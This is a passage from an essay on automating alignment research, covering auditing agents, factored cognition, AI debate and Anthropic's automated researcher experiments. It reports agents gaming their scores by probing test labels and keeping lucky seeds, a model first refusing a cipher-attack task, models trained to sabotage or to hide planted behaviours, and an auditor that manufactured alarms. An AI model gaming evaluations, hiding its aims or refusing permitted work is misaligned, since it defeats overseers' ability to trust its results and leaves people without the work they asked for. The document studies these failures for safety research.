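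HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that could be found efficiently, and Mythos found one. One of its agents had dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

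The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

Mythos partly did what Yudkowsky's deeper skill requires by showing that an assumption behind a system's security was false. But earlier work had already identified the assumption, and the field's rules defined what counted as an attack. Mythos is also too broad to test what a narrow system could do, as are the models behind the year's mathematical results.

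A second project targeted a weakened version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. Claude at first would not work on it because it considered progress impossible, and later proposed switching to another cipher. A researcher kept telling it to stay on target and look for something new. It eventually made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though still far from practical. According to Anthropic, finding the method took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it.

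Failing to find a flaw in a system is much less conclusive than finding one. Before July 2026, experts had examined HAWK for two years and found nothing this serious.

### AI agents that look for hidden aims

Researchers test alignment audits by training a model to have a secret aim or habit and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), three of four human teams succeeded. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) tested an AI agent on the same model, and it found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

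Bricken and his co-authors also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour the researchers have already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This is a different and easier task because the agent doesn't have to decide what to look for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests or inventing citations. The models had been trained not to confess to these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. With the best tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. The agent could make ten guesses per run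 and needed only one to be right, so these rates don't measure false alarms.

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. For example, one model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. An interpretability tool gave the agents a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests, but they still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

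Auditors do far better when told what to look for. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested auditors from three model families on five research runs in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation. Given written criteria for gaming, the auditors caught it in all 15 audits. They raised no alarms in 120 audits of 40 other runs. With so few cases of gaming, the true miss rate could be well above zero, and the result does not cover kinds of gaming that the criteria leave out.

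*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model for a behaviour without guessing which situation triggers it, though the auditor must still guess the behaviour. The method trains the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour, hidden or not, learns to show it more readily than one that doesn't. With 5% of the parameters, one Qwen model reached 64% of the fully trained level for falsely claiming to have run code, but 0% for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

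False alarms matter because an auditor that accuses every model is useless. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for its findings, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing planted in them. The resulting auditor, also based on Haiku 4.5, scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Specialised training therefore made up for some of the difference in general ability, although Haiku is itself a general-purpose language model.

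*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test at Anthropic on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. An automated agent working alone exposed one saboteur. A person who read its transcripts identified all three within two hours and cleared both benign models. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and had usually described the sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual ones, but it then averaged the scores, and twenty damning transcripts out of 2,100 barely change an average. The person looked at the worst cases instead. Sorting transcripts by score is easy to automate, but the person also had to distinguish sabotage from the erratic behaviour that the benign models showed.

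These saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that how readily a model talks about its planted bias correlates strongly (0.79) with how often an auditor who can only converse with it succeeds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours help equally with behaviours that arise naturally.

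### Systems that do not look for flaws

Developers would need much less of this if training produced systems that never searched for flaws. Yudkowsky has the same goal, and in his dialogue he advises developers never to run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, however confident they are that it will fail. An alignment method for a system with no such search would mainly have to handle accidents and honest mistakes, and good average performance might be enough.

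The developers would still have to establish that the system is of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a method fails 0.1% of the time with a system that is not looking for flaws and always fails with one that is. If there is a 1% chance that training has produced the second kind, the total risk is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%.

About nine tenths of that risk comes from the unlikely case that the system is uncooperative. Making the method more reliable for cooperative systems would hardly help until the developers had better evidence about whether theirs was cooperative.

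Getting that evidence is part of alignment. Current training does not guarantee the safer kind, since a British evaluation found AI agents taking unauthorised actions online and showing signs of deception (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, 2026). *AGI Ruin* adds that developers have no general way to give a system particular inner properties or verify that it has them, and that a capable enough system could behave well in order to look aligned. Audits and interpretability have improved since Yudkowsky wrote that in 2022, but researchers have mostly tested them on aims that they had planted in the models themselves.

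The reply still makes the task smaller, because developers would need to check whether a system is searching for flaws rather than anticipate every flaw it might find, and those flaws have no obvious limit. Developers could also check early, while the system is still weaker than its auditors. Yudkowsky doubts this would be enough, because he expects many problems to appear only once systems are dangerous.

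## How alignment might be divided into smaller tasks

Alignment may need new concepts, models of minds and reasoning about adversaries, but one system may not have to supply all three. On this rival view, people could give the parts of the problem to weaker solvers and combine the results. This would reduce alignment to easier problems, but it would require a complete list of parts, a solver for each part that falls well short of AGI, and an easy way to combine the answers.

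Nobody has a complete list of alignment research tasks. Ought, a research non-profit, once offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of them. According to Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, one aim was to make progress on the disagreement about how much AI could help with alignment research. Much of the work falls under six headings, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest to check.

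| Subproblem | How people check success | Main ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties | A proof checker or expert referees go through each step | Mathematical reasoning |
| Running experiments | The code runs and other teams get the same result | Programming and experimental design |
| Interpreting models | Changing a component changes the behaviour as predicted | Forming and testing hypotheses about mechanisms |
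| Building evaluations | The test catches models with known flaws | Anticipating how a model might misbehave |
| Choosing targets | Experts argue, and may never agree | Inventing concepts and judging what matters |
| Judging the whole | Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to find out | Weighing all the other evidence together |

The last column gives some support to the claim that alignment requires a broad range of abilities, since few people are good at everything listed there. However, different systems could handle different rows.

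### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Leike proposed sorting research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, as those with clear criteria of success, where experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

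Fuzziness alone is not a serious obstacle, because developers can train a model on people's judgements when those are reliable, as with whether a picture shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is *systematically* wrong. Training on these judgements would teach a model to repeat the mistakes.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although their work on supervising AI focused on these tasks for much of 2025. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques have nothing to improve.

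He is still optimistic, because researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment, such as how well production models behave in automated audits. If models have poor research taste, he would let them try many things, filter the findings, and have them replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also notes that decisions based on taste take up very little of his team's research time. But the time these decisions take is a poor measure of their importance, because a team can spend a year on a wrong target it chose in an afternoon.

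Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, doubts that anyone can separate the fuzzy part of research from the rest. In a reply to Leike, which he also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argues that every long, seemingly crisp task involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike answered that most of these judgements arguably don't matter much, and that people will keep checking the important results for some time.

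Some small choices matter. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test sees the file name, the experiment may be worthless, even though the code works. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

*benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of software tasks, include too few fuzzy tasks, so their scores might overestimate how well models do long tasks.

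### Splitting a question into easier ones

Ought studied factored cognition, a general method for dividing mental work. Somebody receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier questions. Other workers answer those or split them again, and each sees only the information their own question requires. At each level, somebody combines the answers to the easier questions into an answer to the harder one.

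*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents iterated amplification, a training method based on this idea. Suppose a person has to decide which of two transit systems a city should build. The person asks copies of an AI about the cost, usefulness and risks of each design, then weighs the answers. Training teaches the AI to predict the person's decision directly. The improved AI answers the smaller questions in the next round, which improves the person's decisions, and the cycle repeats.

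At first the AI answers at random, so the person works alone and the AI learns to copy the person's simplest answers. After that, the person and several copies of the AI should always do slightly better together than one copy alone, which gives the AI something to learn from. This works even if splitting the task is so inefficient that ten copies together are only 10% better than one.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the AI has to say where an item will be after some number of shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it will be after 10, and then where an item in that position will be after another 10. The AI learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations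 of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These are good results for problems that split cleanly. However, a hand-written program split the problems in place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems.

### How errors add up

Accuracy in the shuffling task was slightly lower for questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer depended on several answers from the level below. In a large tree of questions, this can ruin the result. Suppose people split a question three ways, split each part three ways again, and continue for six levels. This produces 3⁶ = 729 small questions. If each answer has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

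(1 − e)⁷²⁹.

The chance that every answer at the bottom of the tree is correct is about 48% with an error rate of 0.1%, and under 0.1% with an error rate of 1%. Somebody also has to split each of the tree's other 364 questions and combine the answers to its parts. If each of these 364 steps also goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the 48% falls to about 33%.

One remedy is to ask several workers the same small question and take the majority answer. With three workers, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. The table gives the chance that all 729 answers are right, ignoring errors in splitting the task and combining the answers.

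| Error rate per worker | One worker | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.07% | 80% | 99.3% |

Voting helps this much only if the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each worker is wrong 1% of the time, but all the workers share a tenth of those errors. Then 0.1% of the small questions go wrong no matter how many workers vote, and the chance of a perfect result is at most 48%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes.

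Not every tree is this fragile, because an answer may still be usable despite a few mistakes below it. One false step invalidates a proof, but an estimate of a railway's cost might be good enough even if somebody gets the price of ticket machines wrong.

### Experiments with people and with models

Ought tried factored cognition with human workers. In one experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on a puzzle, each starting from the previous programmer's notes. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes another experiment, which used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

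Participants exposed some of the arguments for false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected larger trees and better guidelines to help. Still, film reviews are much easier to understand than alignment, and these arguments had far fewer than 729 steps.

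Language models have since done far better on a crisp task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, single models had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

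Their system, MAKER, made at least three separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a model picks the right move with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins a lead of *k* votes with probability

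1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of making all million moves correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

Even here, the first two answers for a move were both wrong much more often than chance would predict. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model was confused. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, and the reason is unclear.

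The formula also shows why the method may fail on the hardest alignment questions. If *p* is below one half, as it is for a judge whose errors are systematic, adding votes from similar judges makes the wrong answer more likely to win and creates false confidence in it.

MAKER is strong evidence that unreliable models can carry out a very long plan, but much weaker evidence that they can produce one, because Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt to test execution separately from insight. In a preliminary experiment, they also had some models propose how to split a task and others vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, though that task has a well-known method and a single right answer.

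### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

Judges may not have to check every small answer if somebody can point out a wrong one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate for this purpose in 2018. Suppose one AI writes a long piece of code and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function gives the wrong result, the coder cites the documentation of a software library in its defense, and the reviewer replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The human judge then only has to check which version the company uses.

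The 2018 paper also proved that if two debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. The same judge reading a single written proof can settle problems in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

A debate can find an error quickly. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a billion steps. One states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and the other says whether the error comes before or after that point. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 30 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

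However, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with this assumption using an example that Beth Barnes gave in 2020. A number is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice, who is dishonest, claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

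A dishonest debater can turn an easy question into hard ones and hide the flaw in their argument where nobody can find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose naturally in experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If only one range contains a factor and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

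The new rules reject some correct arguments, because Bob can defeat an argument by doubting many of its steps a little. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion much. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority will still find this even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument with 100 steps that all have to hold is far less stable, since a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

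Bob also needs extra computation that grows with 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each split has few parts.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Proofs are the easiest part of alignment to check, but experts can still miss mistakes in their own proofs unless they write them in a form a computer can verify.

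Debate makes the judge's work easier, but the debaters still have to do the hard work of finding the answer. It could let people supervise an AI much more capable than they are, but it doesn't show that a weaker AI could have found the answer. Honest answers also may not be enough for safety. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules can still reveal information they shouldn't through what they write.

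### Who does the splitting

A critic can accept all this and still argue that splitting the problem requires general intelligence. Knowing which smaller questions would settle a large one often takes more understanding than answering them. In the experiments with the clearest successes, people did the splitting, by writing either a program that split the questions or a strategy for the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues themselves ask whether there are important problems that nobody can split, or that would take too much computation to split well.

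Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task is strictly easier than solving it without help. This is true in a narrow sense, because anybody who can solve a problem can "split" it by ignoring the helpers. But splitting can still be hard, and if nobody can solve alignment alone, perhaps nobody knows how to split it either.

People could do the splitting themselves, since they have general intelligence and nobody has to align them first. The exclusion claim would then be false in the sense that matters for automating alignment, because AIs without general intelligence would do most of the labour. But in the tree with 729 small questions, people would have to handle 364 of the 1,093 jobs. If every job takes the same time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of three. Splitting each question ten ways for three levels gives 1,000 small questions and only 111 larger ones, so the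 limit rises to ten. A tenfold speedup is useful, but far short of the thousands of years of research per week that Leike once spoke of.

The limit is less severe if each subtask is longer. A senior scientist can spend an hour dividing up work that takes a team six months, and AI agents can now work on their own for much longer than a ten-minute turn. But an agent that can manage six months of research is much less narrow than one that moves a disk.

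### Ideas that need the whole problem

Some ideas may occur only to someone who has the whole problem in mind. Alpöge's starting point for the Riemann hypothesis was to combine two quite different methods. If two workers had each known only a different one of these methods, neither would have been likely to think of combining them, and a supervisor would have needed to have the idea before asking for it. Christiano and colleagues concede a related point, that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

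Better notes can solve part of this problem. A worker who spends four of their ten minutes reading has only six left to think, but a language model reads a long document in seconds. Christiano and colleagues also suggest letting workers look up small parts of a large document as they need them. This works when workers know what to look for, but a worker who is missing an insight doesn't know to look for it.

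The Riemann proof also shows that checking can be much easier to divide into small tasks than discovery. A computer verified the proof one step at a time, without needing to understand the whole argument, while finding it took a mathematician and a broadly trained model months of work. If alignment is similar, narrow systems could do much of the checking, even if the central ideas have to come from people or much more general AIs. But checking works this well only for precisely defined tasks.

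### When narrow parts form a general system

Even if hundreds of narrow programs could together solve alignment, the combined system might itself be an AGI. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about advanced AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered such systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually learn to do any task people wanted. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

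Drexler's subtitle describes these services *as* general intelligence, so he would agree with the critic that together they are general. But he disputed that general ability has to take the form of a single agent with its own long-term goals. A city, for example, can do nearly everything people can do, but it doesn't have a plan of its own in the way a person does.

This answers the exclusion claim only if the claim is about single systems. It may still be true that no *collection* of narrow systems could solve alignment without being an AGI, at least if the collection can create any service it lacks. But a fixed collection that covered only the six subproblems would not be an AGI, because it couldn't run a restaurant or drive a van.

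For safety, a system's internal structure may matter more than its label. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny tasks make AI easier to control because each call receives very little information about the world, people can audit it separately, and calls that run independently have less opportunity to collude. This is plausible for a call that moves one disk, but less so for a service that directs other services, since it needs broad information and has a lot of influence.

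Iterated amplification uses the divided questions only to produce training data for a single model, which then answers directly, perhaps in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues note that the training has to cover every smaller question that might come up. For a problem as broad as alignment, the method would therefore train something close to a generalist. Its advantage, if it works, is that people would have supervised each step of the training.

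### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is hard to check, so he proposes automating it in stages. He distinguishes normal science, conceptual research, and research that tries to raise a numerical score. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, in which people run experiments and test hypotheses. Humanity has a good record of judging such work, so he thinks developers can automate it first. They could then use huge amounts of this automated labour to work out how to automate conceptual research safely.

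Some of these experiments could help people judge research directly, for example by testing whether debate leads judges to the truth. Carlsmith doubts that this alone will be enough. He finds it hard to see how such methods could help average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. Other experiments would study the AI that produced the research. If researchers understood how a model's behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, they might have reason to trust its conceptual work even if they couldn't verify each argument.

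Bowkis and colleagues point out a gap in this second approach. Nobody can directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task that nobody can grade. As a substitute, they suggest choosing tasks that experts can grade and other people can't, giving the non-experts AI help, and seeing how close they come to the experts' answers. Researchers could also ask a model to continue research projects that people finished after its training data ends. Automated researchers could run many such experiments, so the suggestion fits Carlsmith's plan well. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from questions that some expert can answer to questions that no expert can.

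Even so, the plan avoids much of the circularity in the AGI-complete argument. The first automated researchers would not have to solve alignment, or even be good at philosophy. They would need to be good at experiments, and their results would need to make the next stage easier to check. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, provided that the AIs aren't secretly sabotaging the research and that developers allow enough time for it. He finds it plausible that either condition will fail. If AIs become dangerous soon after they become good at experiments, there may be little time to use the results.

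## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

Carlsmith's plan starts with research that people can check, and Anthropic tried the kind that is easiest to check in two 2026 studies. In both, copies of Claude worked as automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose alignment methods, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. Both tasks were outcome-gradable, meaning a computer could score every attempt by a measured result.

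### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. If AIs become smarter than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this by having a small model label the training examples for a larger model, then testing whether the larger model does better than the smaller one or merely copies it.

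The teacher in this study had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The agents had to find a training method that made the student perform as well as possible without using the correct answers.

Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

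"Weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the larger model's accuracy after it learns from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the larger model would reach if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. EleutherAI, a research group that has studied the same problem, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0.

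Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, the agents had reached 0.97. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. With the figures in the example, this would be a rise from 64.6% to 79.4%, almost as good as training on correct labels.

The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own. With as many trials as the agents, people might have done much better.

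Most of the agents' ideas were easy to understand. One, which scored 0.93, relied on the fact that a sensible judge gives the same verdict whichever reply comes first. The method tested the student on each pair of replies in both orders and favoured versions of the student whose answers were confident and the same in both orders. Another, which scored 0.75, kept half the training examples, favouring those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples. Wen and colleagues call the second idea alien, but they still spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them.

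### Other datasets and a production model

A method that works on one dataset may depend on quirks of that dataset, so the researchers tested the agents' two best methods for chat on mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double what people had achieved. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's guesses before any training, which were much worse for code.

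The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. This was a single trial of one method, and the researchers suspect that the weak result came from their simple way of extracting the model's preferences, so the news site The Decoder's headline that the results had "vanished in production" is a little strong. Still, nobody has shown that any of these methods helps a production model.

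### How the agents exploited the scoring

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the student had to judge whether an answer was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which revealed the right labels directly.

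Another trick worked on any task with two possible answers. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one of them and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. The agents used this to find the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about. They also trained the same method many times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made during training), kept the luckiest result and built on it.

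None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after each fix the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught using these tricks, but they had let the agents query the test set an unlimited number of times, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the methods work.

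Developers often check a method by testing it on data that differs from its training data, such as harder problems of the same type. In the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed these tests, because the harder problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used more tests and stricter rules. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one at a time. For each behaviour, they aimed to raise scores on three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a further test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement carried over. Some of these held-out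 tests were much closer to the original benchmarks than others, as four of the behaviours illustrate.

| Failure | Behaviour | What was new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | A different dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | More games from the same benchmark |
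| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | Questions on European data protection law from the same benchmark |

The other six were jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), deception, hallucination, social bias, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

A team of five agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A second copy of Claude then checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

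For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model scores 0.5 before training and 0.8 after, the method has closed 60% of the gap to 1.0. The formula resembles PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

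Anthropic reports that the winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The chosen methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models in most conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates situations designed to elicit bad behaviour from another.

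The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. Some of their methods raised the score by making the model refuse almost everything, so that it answered only 6% of harmless requests. An extra check rejected these methods.

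### What a better score bought

For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also used Petri to audit methods from different points on the leaderboard. Petri rates behaviour from 1 to 10, and a lower score means safer behaviour.

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Bottom tenth | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

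Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement seen in the audit, and methods at the top did little or no better. We would expect this if the later leaderboard gains were specific to the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, and they acknowledge that the audit score might still be improving too slowly for this comparison to detect.

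The agents' methods also probably made models worse at following instructions. A method failed the capability check only if the model trained with it scored clearly below the untrained model on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could have been noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times.

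The paper's wording became more cautious. In August its title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and limits it to "well-characterized" failures, and the abstract now says "largely preserving". The later wording is fairer, given the results for instruction-following.

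### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

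The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents' figure is also the best score from roughly 150 methods, and picking the best score favours lucky ones. For example, if all 150 methods were equally good and noise moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high.

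The size of the agents' lead over humans also depends on which results are averaged. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. This compares the best method from each run with a typical human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead.

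Both methods trained the small model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without any. Before this training, the model would say that the capital of Australia is Canberra when simply asked, but would name another city if a user offered a tip for the answer they wanted to hear. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an inserted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without also contradicting true statements.

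The argument that the agents cost less than people is stronger than the argument that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight-hour proposal. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

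### Whether the agents needed human ideas

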